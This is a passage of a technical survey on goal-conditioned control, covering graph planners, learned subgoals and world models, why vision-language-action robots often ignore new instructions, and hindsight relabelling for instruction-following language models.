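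Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method in simulated houses, where the agent receives camera images of its surroundings and its goal. With the planner, it reached about 90% of goals at every distance from 2 to 20 steps. Without the planner, the same kind of policy's success rate fell quickly with distance. They then trained the agent on 100 houses and tested it on 22 others, collecting 1,000 random observations in each new house to build its graph. The agent reached almost 80% of goals ten steps away, compared with less than 20% without the planner. At twenty steps, the figures were 40% and nearly zero. The weights stayed the same, so building a graph of a new environment can partly make up for not having trained there.

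An earlier graph-search method came second in the original house. Swapping the two methods' policies made no difference, but the newer method's distances predicted much more accurately which states the policy could reach. The newer method's advantage therefore seems to come from its distances.

### Searching for subgoals that nobody stored

A planner can also invent its waypoints. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2019), in *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, use a value function V(s,g,t) that predicts how far from g the policy will still be after t steps, with the sign reversed. A value of 0 means that it will arrive. For a plan with subgoals g₁ to g_K, the program computes one value per stretch and looks for the subgoals that minimise

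max(|V(s,g₁,t)|, |V(g₁,g₂,t)|, …, |V(g_K,g,t)|) − λ Σ log p(z_k).

The first term is the worst stretch. Minimising it worked better than minimising the sum, which can be low even when one stretch is impossible, if the others are easy.

The second term is needed when the subgoals are images. Three small images contain more than 10,000 numbers, and most combinations of numbers are not pictures of anything. When the planner searched over pixels directly, it found meaningless images that the value function scored highly. Nasiriany and colleagues therefore trained a network to compress real images into short vectors z and turn vectors back into images. The planner searches over z, and the second term penalises vectors that are unlikely to correspond to real images. It searches with the *cross-entropy method*, which draws many candidates, keeps the best, draws new ones near them and repeats.

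In one test, a simulated robot arm had to push a puck to a target and then move its hand elsewhere. A policy trained for stretches of 25 steps did badly by itself. With three planned subgoals, it left the puck less than 10 cm from the target after 400,000 steps of training experience. The next best method, a policy of the same kind trained for goals 100 steps away, needed five times as much experience. In another test, a simulated ant had to walk around a long wall, and only the agent with the planner reached the goal.

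### Learning to propose the waypoint

*HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) replaces the planner with a second network. A high-level policy takes the state and the goal and outputs a compressed representation of a subgoal k steps ahead. A low-level policy takes the subgoal and outputs an action. Both policies learn from the same value function.

This helps because one step makes little difference to a long journey, so small errors in the values can hide which step is better. Suppose an agent on a line has to reach a goal T steps away, and the random error in each value has a standard deviation of σ times the distance. A single policy that compares a step left with a step right chooses wrongly with probability

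Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With two levels, the probability is at most

Φ(−√2 / (σ√((T/k)² + 1))) + Φ(−√2 / (σ√(k² + 1))).

For T = 49, k = 7 and σ = 0.1, the single policy is wrong 39% of the time and the two-level policy at most 5%. The formulas assume independent errors, which is doubtful because neural networks tend to make similar errors for similar states. But the two-level policy also did better in experiments. On two datasets from a very large ant maze, HIQL succeeded in 53% and 39% of attempts, compared with 22% and 30% for a single policy trained with a similar value function. In image-based mazes that were not in the training data, it succeeded in 78%, compared with 60%.

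HIQL does not search at run time. One pass through the high-level network gives a subgoal, and one pass through the low-level network gives an action. Any comparison between subgoals happened during training, which gave more weight to recorded subgoals with higher values. The method is therefore amortised, and it fails the fourth check. Park and colleagues list avoiding the overhead of planning as one of its advantages. But the subgoal is a separate output, so another program can replace it.

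*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHARSA, a method slightly closer to search. At run time, SHARSA draws several subgoals from a learned distribution and keeps the one with the highest estimated value, so it compares individual subgoals but not routes to the final goal.

### The same policies with and without search

Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, added a graph planner to five kinds of trained policy without changing any weights. Most of these policies had learned discounted values, with −1 for each step before the goal, so the program first converts values into steps:

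d = log_γ(1 + (1 − γ)V)

With γ = 0.9, a value of −3.44 corresponds to four steps. The graph has 4,000 states, or 0.4% of the recorded data. The program computes one path per episode. At each step, it gives the policy the final goal if that is within a set range. Otherwise, it gives the policy the farthest waypoint within that range, or the next waypoint on the path if none ahead is in range.

The table shows percentage success rates in the two largest mazes for simulated bodies. The agent was trained on short walks, which it has to join together.

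| Policy | Ant, alone | Ant, with search | Humanoid, alone | Humanoid, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIQL | 1.4 | 78.6 | 4.4 | 78.1 |
| GCIQL, without levels | 0.0 | 32.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Quasimetric learning | 2.0 | 52.2 | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| SAW, one policy trained from a two-level method | 0.0 | 36.8 | 0.0 | 79.8 |
| OTA, with values on two time scales | 35.2 | 71.0 | 81.6 | 88.8 |

HIQL already proposes subgoals, but searching over its value function worked far better here than using its learned proposals. When the recordings from the same ant maze contained long walks, search barely changed HIQL's success rate, from 65% to 66%. In the humanoid maze, however, search raised it from 16% to 85% even with long recordings.

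In Opryshko and colleagues' full results, search reduced the quasimetric agent's success rate in a medium-sized ant maze from 62% to 40%. This doesn't quite support their claim that there is no risk in trying the planner because it falls back on the original policy when it can't help.

### Planning over predicted futures

The planners above choose states and leave the actions to a policy. Others do without the policy and search over actions with a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. In a *latent* world model, an encoder converts each camera image into a vector z, and the predictions are vectors too. If the goal image has the vector z_g, the planner looks for the sequence of H actions that minimises

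J = ‖ẑ_(H+1) − z_g‖²,

where ẑ_(H+1) is the predicted vector after the last action. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) uses the cross-entropy method with 300 candidates in each of 30 rounds, so the program scores 9,000 imagined sequences each time it plans. The agent carries out the beginning of the best one and plans again from the new image.

This is direct optimisation, and the goal enters it only through z_g. But *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) points out that the agent approaches its goal only if a smaller distance between vectors means real progress. A model with no special training for changes in appearance succeeded in 72% of attempts at a block-pushing task when the scene always looked the same, but in only 9% when the scene had 24 different appearances. Training the model differently raised success with varied appearances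 to 77% with the same kind of planner, so the original failure came from the model, not from too little search. The scoring rule also affects success. In *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026), adding a comparison of predicted physical states to the score raised average success on four tasks from 91% to 96.5%.

Long tasks remain difficult. According to *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), planning on a single time scale can get stuck when the agent must first move away from its goal. Prediction errors also accumulate, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. The paper addresses these problems by planning on several time scales. *SAGE* (2026) keeps the world model fixed and improves the intermediate targets and candidate actions.

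A robot can also predict a future without searching. *Act2Goal* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a video model the current image and a goal image. The model generates features of the frames in between, closely spaced at first and then farther apart, and a second network uses these features to produce movements. The system generates one future and doesn't compare it with others, so it fails the fourth check even though it produces something like a plan.

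In unfamiliar simulated scenes, Act2Goal picked up two bottles in 43% of attempts, compared with 6% for π0.5, a vision-language-action model adapted to take goal images. It was worse at moving a can, succeeding in 13% of attempts against 42% for π0.5. Zhou and colleagues compared it only with other policies, not with the same policy without a world model, so these figures don't show how much the predicted frames contribute. The spacing of those frames mattered in a narrower test, where a real robot wrote long words absent from its training data. It succeeded in 88% of attempts with the mixed spacing and in none with a fixed horizon. The robot's success at an unfamiliar insertion task rose from 30% to 90%, but that gain came from further training with hindsight relabelling.

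### How planning fails

| Fault | Sign in the plan | Sign when the agent moves |
|---|---|---|
| False short edge | The route is implausibly short | It pushes against an obstacle with the waypoint behind it |
| Gap in the stored states | There is no path, or one stretch covers much of the distance | It behaves as it did without the planner |
| Subgoal out of the policy's reach | Often none | It gets stuck or overshoots near a waypoint |
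| Too much computation | None | It pauses before moving |

A shortest-path algorithm tends to choose routes with underestimated distances, because an edge that is wrongly short makes the whole route look shorter than it is. If the estimate from b2 to d2 in the maze example were 2 instead of 4, the planner would choose a three-step route through the wall. Eysenbach and colleagues call such edges "wormholes". They trained three value functions separately and combined their estimates, which raised success by 10 to 20% on goals at least ten steps away.

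Stricter limits on edges can leave the planner without a path. In the largest ant maze, a hard limit did this to HIQL's planner in 99% of episodes, and success fell to 2%. Opryshko and colleagues instead keep long edges but give them very high weights, so the planner uses a doubtful edge only if it has no better route. For a threshold τ, an edge of length x ≥ τ has weight x·1000^(x/τ). With τ = 12, an edge of 11 steps has weight 11, one of 12 steps has weight 12,000, and one of 24 steps has weight 24 million.

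A penalty cannot make up for missing states. Success in the ant maze fell from 81% with 8,000 stored states to 29% with 125. On four robot-arm tasks, search added at most two percentage points, because the data contained few states between the start and the goal. A designer can detect this shortage before running the agent by dividing the longest stretch of the plan by the direct distance estimate. The ratio was 0.04 to 0.22 in the mazes and 0.46 to 0.62 on the robot-arm tasks.

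A low ratio doesn't guarantee success. GCIQL's ratio was 0.11 in the humanoid maze, but search achieved nothing there because the policy was unreliable even over short distances. Subgoals that a network generates are riskier still, because they may not exist at all. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most agents that generate subgoals pursue them without checking whether they are feasible. Adding a second network that learned to reject infeasible subgoals improved several kinds of agent.

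World models make similar errors when the environment changes. *Adapt for Planning, not Just prediction* (2026) describes a method that updates the model from the agent's latest moves before it plans again and restores the original weights after the task.

Graph search takes fairly little computation. With 1,000 stored states, there are a million distances to estimate, but the program can compute these and the shortest paths between the states in advance. Each decision then needs only the distances from the current state to the stored states and from the stored states to the goal. Opryshko and colleagues' planner took 35 to 100 seconds to build a graph, about a second to find a path and 1.5 milliseconds per action. Planning more often can also hurt. When the planner found a new path each time the agent strayed, HIQL's success rate in the largest humanoid maze fell from 78% to 33%, apparently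 because the agent kept changing course.

### When a better policy catches up

Planning helps when the goal is far away, the policy is reliable over short distances and the stored states cover the route. It adds little once the policy has learned to handle distant goals directly, as Myers and colleagues' planning-invariant policies do. In the largest humanoid maze, OTA without a planner (82%) did slightly better than HIQL with one (78%), although the planner also improved OTA.

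More data and larger networks may not be enough to solve long tasks. Park, Frans and colleagues trained four standard offline methods on up to a billion recorded steps, a thousand times the usual amount. None could solve all four of their long tasks, and all failed completely at the hardest, which involved eight cubes. A network 35 times larger did not solve the problem either. The conditions were favourable, since the methods received exact states as input and no goal required generalising beyond the data.

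"Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable" attributes the failure to long horizons. Temporal-difference learning corrects each estimate with another estimate, so errors accumulate over many steps. Updates that span several steps helped substantially, and SHARSA, which also splits the policy into levels, generally did best. These changes shorten the horizon during training, much as a planner does at run time.

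Eysenbach and colleagues tried feeding the planner's results back into training by using the lengths of planned paths to correct the value function, but this slowed learning and sometimes prevented it from converging.

If a designer already has a trained policy and some of its data, it makes sense to try a graph planner first, since building one takes minutes. If the agent then fails on the short stretches between waypoints, more search won't help and the policy needs further training.

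## Robots and game agents that take instructions in words

The planners in the previous section gave their policies states or images as goals, which suits a program but not a person who wants a robot to clear the table. A *vision-language-action model* is a robot policy that takes its goal as a sentence and outputs movements. It is built on a network already trained on large amounts of text and images. The policy has the form π(a|o,l), where l is the instruction and o is the robot's *observation*, the camera images and joint positions it has in place of the full state.

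A sentence can describe almost any goal, but it doesn't always change what the robot does. In tests, researchers found that several leading models often carried on with the usual task when told to do something else.

### From a sentence to a movement

The instruction enters the network much as a prompt enters a language model. A program splits it into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector. An image encoder turns the camera pictures into vectors of the same size. The pretrained network processes all the vectors together, which lets it connect the word "bowl" with the part of the picture that shows a bowl. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that an instruction typically takes up dozens of tokens and the images hundreds or thousands, so the words may have little influence.

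Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the breakthrough to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. RT-2 is a language model that also accepts images, and Google trained it to generate robot actions directly as tokens. Its designers divided the range of each movement, such as the hand's shift to the left or right, into 256 intervals, and the network picks one interval after another the way it would write words. OpenVLA, a 2024 model with public weights, works the same way.

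Most later models output a *chunk* of several successive movements at once. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, compare seven models, including these:

| Model | How it produces movements |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Predicts a whole chunk directly as numbers |
| π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 | Turn random numbers into a chunk by flow matching |
| CogACT | Does the same by diffusion, which removes noise in steps |
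| TBD-VLA | Fills in hidden tokens, one block after another |

Training is mostly imitation. People steer robots through tasks, someone labels each recording with an instruction, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded movements. When the outputs are tokens, training minimises the average of −log π(a|o,l), which is the loss for goal-conditioned imitation with a sentence in place of g. These models are therefore amortised policies. A flow or diffusion model produces a chunk in several steps, but it refines a single chunk without comparing it with others, so it fails the fourth check.

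### Writing the instruction after the episode

Labelled demonstrations are expensive, and hindsight relabelling is an obvious way to get more, but it is harder when the goals are sentences. A program can relabel a maze run that ends at d2 by using d2 itself as the new goal, whereas a person or another model has to describe the result when a robot ends up holding a small green key, and can describe it wrongly.

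In *HIGhER*, Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019) trained a second network to write the instructions. Their agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid with ten objects and receives instructions such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball". When it picks up the right object, the instruction also correctly describes the final state, so the pair becomes a training example for the second network. After 1,000 such successes, the second network starts writing new instructions for failed episodes.

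At that point it described only about a fifth of final states correctly, but the agent's success rate began to rise. It ended up almost as high as with labels from a perfect program, with which the agent soon succeeded in about 40% of episodes. Ordinary Q-learning reached only about 10%. In a separate test, a program wrote correct labels and then swapped each of the four attributes, such as the colour, with a probability of one half. Only one label in sixteen was entirely correct, but the agent still did 80% as well as with perfect labels. Label errors may matter unusually little in this task, since on average fewer than two attributes are enough to identify an object.

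The second network could also describe combinations of attributes it had never seen together, such as a large dark blue key. That result is about the labels and doesn't show that the agent could fetch such a key.

HIGhER's labels can contain only words that appeared in its instructions. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removes this limit by using a pretrained language model. A program writes a text description of an episode of Craftax, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and the language model proposes instructions that the agent might have been following. Some simpler instructions come from fixed rules, because the language model makes mistakes. The agent's reward is the similarity between an embedding of its latest move and an embedding of the instruction, and it receives no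 reward from the game itself. The episode counts as a success once the similarity exceeds a threshold. A low threshold speeds up learning at first but also rewards half-finished tasks.

The trained agent succeeded in 33% of attempts, averaged over the game's 22 goals. It achieved about ten of the goals at least sometimes, compared with fewer than four for the other methods. It placed a table in 96% of attempts and defeated a zombie in 88%, which none of the other methods learned to do. One of those methods, which Zhang and colleagues included as an approximate upper limit, trained on the game's true rewards but did better than the new agent only at a few goals, such as waking up. The new agent's memory held only ten instructions at a time, so it may have lost its skill at rare ones.

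The researchers then reworded every goal in six ways, for example "pick up logs from the ground" for "collect wood". Their agent still scored higher than the others on the new wordings. The other agents scored almost the same on old and new wordings, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that this was because they repeated a few simple actions whatever the instruction was, not because they were robust to rewording.

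STEVE-1, a Minecraft agent from 2023, trains mostly without written labels. It uses a pretrained network that converts both video clips and sentences into vectors. During training, its goal is the vector of a later clip from the same recording. Another network then learns to turn an operator's sentence into such a vector. Google DeepMind's SIMA agents play many commercial 3D games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse. In a game left out of its training, the first SIMA agent, from 2024, did nearly as well on average as an agent trained specifically on that game. SIMA 2, from 2025, builds on the Gemini language model and can carry out instructions in unfamiliar games such as ASKA.

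### What was new in the makers' tests

A success rate on "new" tasks is hard to interpret without knowing what was new about them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, a product page for a model from September 2025, gives separate scores for different kinds of novelty. These are progress scores, which give credit for partly finished tasks, so a score of 0.70 does not mean that the robot succeeded in 70% of attempts.

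| What differed from training | Progress score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.83 |
| Appearance of the scene | 0.81 |
| Instruction | 0.76 |
| Whole task | 0.70 |
| Movements required | 0.54 |

New instructions lowered the score much less than new movements did. This fits the models' design, because they start from a network pretrained on an enormous variety of sentences but no robot movements.

A later model in the same series, Gemini Robotics 2.5, came out on 10 November 2026. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, according to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Compared with an earlier model, its success rate rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% at moving a hanging mug to a table, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from 凤凰网, reports that a humanoid robot sorted metal brackets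 with 96% success in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, but that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts. These rates measure skill at particular tasks and, unlike the 2025 scores, don't separate familiar instructions from new ones.

Another leading developer, Physical Intelligence, makes the π models. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes the company's report that its π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms, although all its folding demonstrations came from much smaller robots. The model had used the industrial arms for other tasks, so only the combination of arms and task was new, as with unpaired goals in the maze.

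For many new jobs, though, the makers still expect customers to retrain the model. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service that lets customers upload recordings of their own tasks, fine-tune the model's weights on them and run it on their robots. A sentence alone can redirect the robot only to tasks covered by this training or close to it.

Researchers usually compare models with public weights on LIBERO, a benchmark with a simulated robot arm. Its most common version has 40 tasks in four suites. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the training tasks, with the same instructions, objects and conditions for success. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and by too little for people to see. Scores above 95% on LIBERO are therefore no evidence that a model can achieve any kind of new goal.

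LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO, changes the camera angle, lighting, wording and other conditions. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a recent model, ABot-M0, succeeded in 97% of attempts on LIBERO, 80% on LIBERO-Plus, and 84% on the LIBERO-Plus variants that change only the wording. It adds that such results don't show that the model understands all variations in language.

### Keeping the scene and changing the words

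The first of the five checks holds the state fixed and changes the command. With a robot, the simplest way is to replace the instruction with nonsense. When Zhou and colleagues replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx", the robot made almost the same movements and still picked up the salad dressing. When they kept the original instruction but removed the bottle, the robot grasped at the empty spot.

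*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that these models may pay little attention to their instructions. Of the seven kinds of change it tested, rewording the instruction caused the second-smallest drop in success, 25 percentage points on average and 16 for OpenVLA-OFT. This could mean that the models were good at language, responded to a few keywords, or largely ignored the text. The keyword explanation was unlikely because some of the rewordings had replaced the keywords too. When the researchers left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the suite that varies the object. When they replaced "alphabet soup" with "tomato sauce" in the instruction and made similar swaps in other tasks, success fell nearly to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object.

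Fang and colleagues ran both tests on three models. They removed the instructions from the standard tasks and wrote 50 new tasks for the same scenes. For these, they recorded how often the robot did the new task and how often it did the old one instead. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Model | Old task, with instruction | Old task, no instruction | New instruction, did the new task | New instruction, did the old task |
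|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

Some failures at the new tasks reflect a lack of skill. π0.5 touched the right object in 31% of attempts but finished the task in only 13%. However, a lack of skill doesn't explain why it completed the old task in 61% of attempts. The results for π0 show why the first two checks need to be separate. Its behaviour depends on the text, since removing the instruction ruins its performance, but it carried out new instructions even less often than π0.5 did.

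*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) shows which part of the instruction has the least effect by changing one element at a time in 59 additional tasks set in the original LIBERO scenes. Hou and Zhao checked in the simulator that every task was possible, then ran π0.5 on each one 20 times.

| What changed in the instruction | Number of tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 93.8% |
| Drawer action, such as opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |
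| Which kind of object to pick up | 38 | 29.3% |
| Which of several similar objects, described by its position | 5 | 11.0% |
| Where to put the object | 13 | 0% |

In 260 attempts, π0.5 never put an object in the new place. The average for new objects combines success rates from 0% to 80%, and the successes apparently came in tasks that resembled something in training. On LIBERO-Plus, the same model succeeds in about 85% of attempts. The rate is higher because LIBERO-Plus changes the wording or the scene but keeps the task, so a robot that repeats its usual behavior usually succeeds.

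The most recent of these tests is evidence that the models don't simply ignore the text. In LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues added distracting content to the instruction without changing the task. At the mildest level, five of the seven models kept 60% to 73% of their normal success rate, while OpenVLA-OFT kept 0.5% and AVA-VLA kept 1.6%. Yet OpenVLA-OFT had kept about two thirds of its success when the instruction was reworded, ambiguous or misspelt, and it completes most tasks with no instruction at all. Extra words could not hurt this model if the text had no effect on it. Its movements seem to depend on whether the text looks familiar, and hardly at all on what the text means. The experiment doesn't show whether the drop is caused by the extra text's length, its format or something else about it.

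### How an instruction becomes redundant

These failures follow from ordinary training if the scene predicts the task. Suppose every recorded walk in the maze that starts at a1 goes straight to e1, and every walk that starts at a2 goes straight to a5. The two routes share no cell, so the agent's position is always enough to predict where it is going. A network that uses only the position can predict every recorded action. If an operator puts the agent at a1 and enters a5 as the goal, the agent has not been trained to turn north there.

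More generally, the lowest imitation loss that any network can reach is the conditional entropy H(a|o,l), the uncertainty about the action that remains once the observation and instruction are known. If each scene in the data goes with only one instruction, then l adds no information to o, and

H(a|o,l) = H(a|o).

A policy that ignores the instruction can reach the same loss as one that obeys it, and may be easier to learn.

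Most LIBERO scenes have a single task, which comes close to this condition. The exception is the Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene. Hou and Zhao note that if k tasks share a scene, a policy that ignores its instruction can succeed in at most 1/k of attempts, which is 10% here. In Fang and colleagues' tests on this suite, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 both scored about 98% with instructions, but only 10.0% and 10.2% without them. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT scored 98% with or without instructions. The same network therefore uses its instruction only where training made it necessary.

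Fang and colleagues describe the balance between scene and words with Bayes' rule:

P(a|o,l) ∝ P(a|o) · P(l|a,o)

The robot's choice of action depends on what it would do from the picture alone and on how well the instruction fits each action. When the picture strongly favours one action, the instruction has to fit another much better to change the outcome. To test this, the object of the old task was removed from 15 scenes while the new instructions were kept. Average success over the three models rose from 20% to 40%, because the old object had been drawing the robot away from tasks it could otherwise do.

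Larger datasets don't necessarily solve this. According to an audit that Hou and Zhao cite, fewer than 2% of the instructions in the datasets used to train such models are unique, so a model may train on thousands of recordings whose wording varies very little.

### Strengthening the instruction

Fang and colleagues' own remedy leaves the weights unchanged. At each step, a program computes one chunk of movements with the instruction and another without it, and exaggerates the difference:

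a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

Suppose the tomato sauce is to the right and the usual soup is to the left. Without an instruction, the hand would move 2 cm to the left (−2), and with "pick up the tomato sauce" it would move 1 cm to the left (−1). The instruction shifts the movement 1 cm toward the sauce, which is too little to change its direction. Multiplying this shift by ω = 3 gives −2 + 3 × 1 = +1, so the hand moves 1 cm to the right.

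One version runs the same model with a blank instruction, and the other trains a separate network that never receives instructions. On the new tasks, π0.5's success rate rose from 13% to 17% with the first version and to 22% with the second. The share of attempts in which it did the old task fell from 61% to 44% and 36%, respectively. On real robots, the second version raised success by an average of 17 percentage points. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 0.4% to 2.1%. This would be expected if its two chunks hardly differ, because the formula can only amplify an effect the instruction already has.

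The other remedy is to collect data in which the instruction matters. Hou and Zhao recorded about 150 demonstrations each for 16 of their additional tasks and trained π0.5 on various combinations. They then tested it on additional tasks from the training data.

| Additional tasks in training | Original tasks in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4% | 90% |
| 5 | 1 | 0% | 28% |
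| 5 | 40 | 0% | 4% |
| 16 | 0 | 26% | 6% |
| 16 | 40 | 26% | 28% |

The single-task result shows that the robot can learn the movements, but it doesn't show whether the robot uses the words, because the network can again succeed without them. With more tasks the results are poor, even though the model's training included demonstrations of every one. Hou and Zhao's conclusion that there is a fundamental limit to how much varied language such models can learn seems too strong. They trained only a small set of added weights on a single graphics card and tested each task five or ten times. π0.5 had also already learned to distinguish the ten tasks of the Goal suite by their instructions, in a single scene, with 98% success. The experiment shows that a modest amount of extra training doesn't repair the model, but it doesn't show what training on varied instructions from the start would achieve.

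Hindsight labels could supply some of that variety with little effort, but only for things the robot has done. If it always puts the bowl on the plate, a label describing it putting the bowl on the stove would be false.

### A language model that instructs the robot

Long or unusual requests are difficult for a single policy even when it can carry out each part. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction asked for both. The usual solution is to split the system into a planner and a low-level policy, as in the previous section, with sentences as the subgoals.

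Google DeepMind uses one model to plan a robot's steps and another to carry them out. Google DeepMind (2025) paired Gemini Robotics 1.5 with a reasoning model and reported that the combination generalises better to longer tasks and more varied surroundings. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how the next generation divides the work. The reasoning model, ER 2, reads the user's request, observes the room and works out the steps. It passes them to the vision-language-action model, which moves the robot. ER 2 tracks progress until the task is done and can try to correct a step that fails. The Mercedes-Benz trial used the same arrangement, with a reasoning model following the overall job and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moving the arms and hands.

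In such a system, an operator's sentence redirects the reasoning model. The motor policy receives a series of short instructions, which can stay close to those in its training data even when the operator's request is new. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes this effect in its own two-level system, where the planner handles any rewording of the request and the part that moves the arm never receives it. The system still had trouble when objects were in unfamiliar places, because the planner can't supply movements that the motor policy hasn't learned.

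Someone could also misuse the robot through its upper level. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Jailbreak test consists of several hundred harmful requests disguised as normal ones. 凤凰网 reports that ER 2 resisted 82% of them and Gemini 4 Argon, a newer general-purpose model, 99.5%. Neither figure applies to the motor policy, which is a separate model.

Splitting the system into a reasoning model and a motor policy does not by itself fix a policy that follows the scene instead of the instruction. If the reasoning model correctly writes "put the bowl on the stove" but the policy has only ever put that bowl on the plate, the bowl may still end up on the plate. The reasoning model could detect the failure and repeat the instruction, but this would probably not help if the policy behaves as π0.5 did in Hou and Zhao's tests.

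The two levels also differ on the fourth check. The motor policy produces one chunk of movements without comparing alternatives. The reasoning model writes a plan, but neither the plan nor its success shows whether the model compared it with others. The short instructions are readable, so an operator can log them and see which level is at fault. If the log contains the wrong step, a clearer request may correct it. If the step is right but the arm does something else, the operator has to change the scene or retrain the motor policy.

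## Language models steered by prompts

The reasoning model at the top of a two-level robot is a language model that its operator redirects with a prompt. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) defines a formal correspondence between prompts and goals and uses it to apply hindsight relabelling to language models.

### The prompt as a goal

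A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Zhang and colleagues match this process to a goal-conditioned policy.

| Goal-conditioned policy | Language model |
|---|---|
| Goal | The instruction, p |
| State | The question, q, and the answer so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Reward | A score for how well the text fits the instruction |

The policy π(a|s,g) is then the model's next-token probability,

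M(eᵢ₊₁ | p, q, e₀, …, eᵢ),

where e₀ to eᵢ are the tokens already written. In one of their examples, p is a request for the sentiment of a sentence and q is "I like this movie." A good first action is "positive". If p were a request for a French translation, the state would be the same but the best action would be a French word.

The language model has also been called a world model, because its own output determines the next state. This is a loose use of the term. The next state is just the old text with one more token at the end, so the model doesn't need to predict the result of a single action. This certainty helps, since imitating the actions that led to an outcome goes wrong mainly when the outcome depended on luck. The next state becomes uncertain again when a user or a website adds text between the model's turns.

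### Learning from wrong answers

The method alternates between two phases. In the first, the model answers questions under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem", with enough randomness to produce varied answers. In the second, a program checks each answer and, if it is wrong, changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". The model then trains to produce each answer when given the instruction that fits it. For example, if the model counted five fruits in a list of six, that answer becomes a training example for the instruction to generate a wrong answer.

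As with Srivastava and colleagues' agents, the network might learn to ignore the command. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a second loss:

L = −Σᵢ log [P(oᵢ | qᵢ, pᵢ) / Σₖ P(oᵢ | qₖ, pₖ)]

Here oᵢ is the answer to question qᵢ under instruction pᵢ. The loss is low when an answer is much more probable with its own question and instruction than with the other question-instruction pairs. But most of those pairs probably contain a different question too, so the model could reduce much of this loss by using the question alone.

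They tested the method on 12 reasoning tasks with FLAN-T5-large, a small model by present standards. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Average of 12 tasks | Tracking five swapped objects | Sorting words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 16 | 1 |
| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method | 35 | 16 | 1 |
| Imitating its own correct answers | 56 | 16 | 3 |
| Imitating answers supplied with the data | 64 | 17 | 25 |
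| Hindsight relabelling | 68 | 61 | 3 |

Three of the twelve tasks account for about three quarters of the lead over imitating only correct answers. The comparison with PPO is weaker evidence, because PPO trained only two layers of the network.

As far as the researchers knew, this was the first use of hindsight relabelling on a language model. The correspondence covers every possible instruction, but the experiments used only two, so in practice the model was closer to a return-conditioned policy with returns of 0 and 1. The published accuracies all come from requests for a correct answer, so they don't show whether the model would give a wrong answer when asked for one.

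### Quality labels and requested lengths

The two instructions work as *quality labels*. A *control code* is a similar label for the kind of text, such as its genre or source. Developers put the label in front of each training text, and the model learns to continue from the label accordingly:

P(text | label) ∝ P(text) · P(label | text)

The label steers the model towards one part of the training data, as a requested return does for a decision transformer. Labelling is also a form of hindsight relabelling, because someone writes the label after the text exists. Zhang and colleagues suggest a finer scale, with instructions such as to give an answer that ranks at about 75% in the training data. Asking for something better than any training text would require extrapolation, as would asking a decision transformer for a return that no training episode reached.

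Models don't always produce the length a prompt requests, even though length is easier to check than quality. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o was given one instruction at a time and satisfied 98% of requests to include keywords, but only 62% to 81% of those about the number of characters or sentences.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer, to follow a requested length. They added "Think for N tokens" to maths problems, with N between 100 and 4,000, and used reinforcement learning with the reward

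r = C − 0.0003 × |N − tokens written|,

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If N is 1,000 and the model writes 1,500 tokens, a correct answer earns 0.85. A wrong answer of exactly the right length earns 0, so overrunning is worthwhile if it leads to the right answer.

On maths problems, the average answer length was within about 3% of the requested length. This average overstates the model's precision, because answers that are too long cancel out answers that are too short. The root-mean-square error was 18%, and longer training reduced it to 10%. On general reasoning problems outside the training data, the average was off by 21% and the root-mean-square error was 31%.

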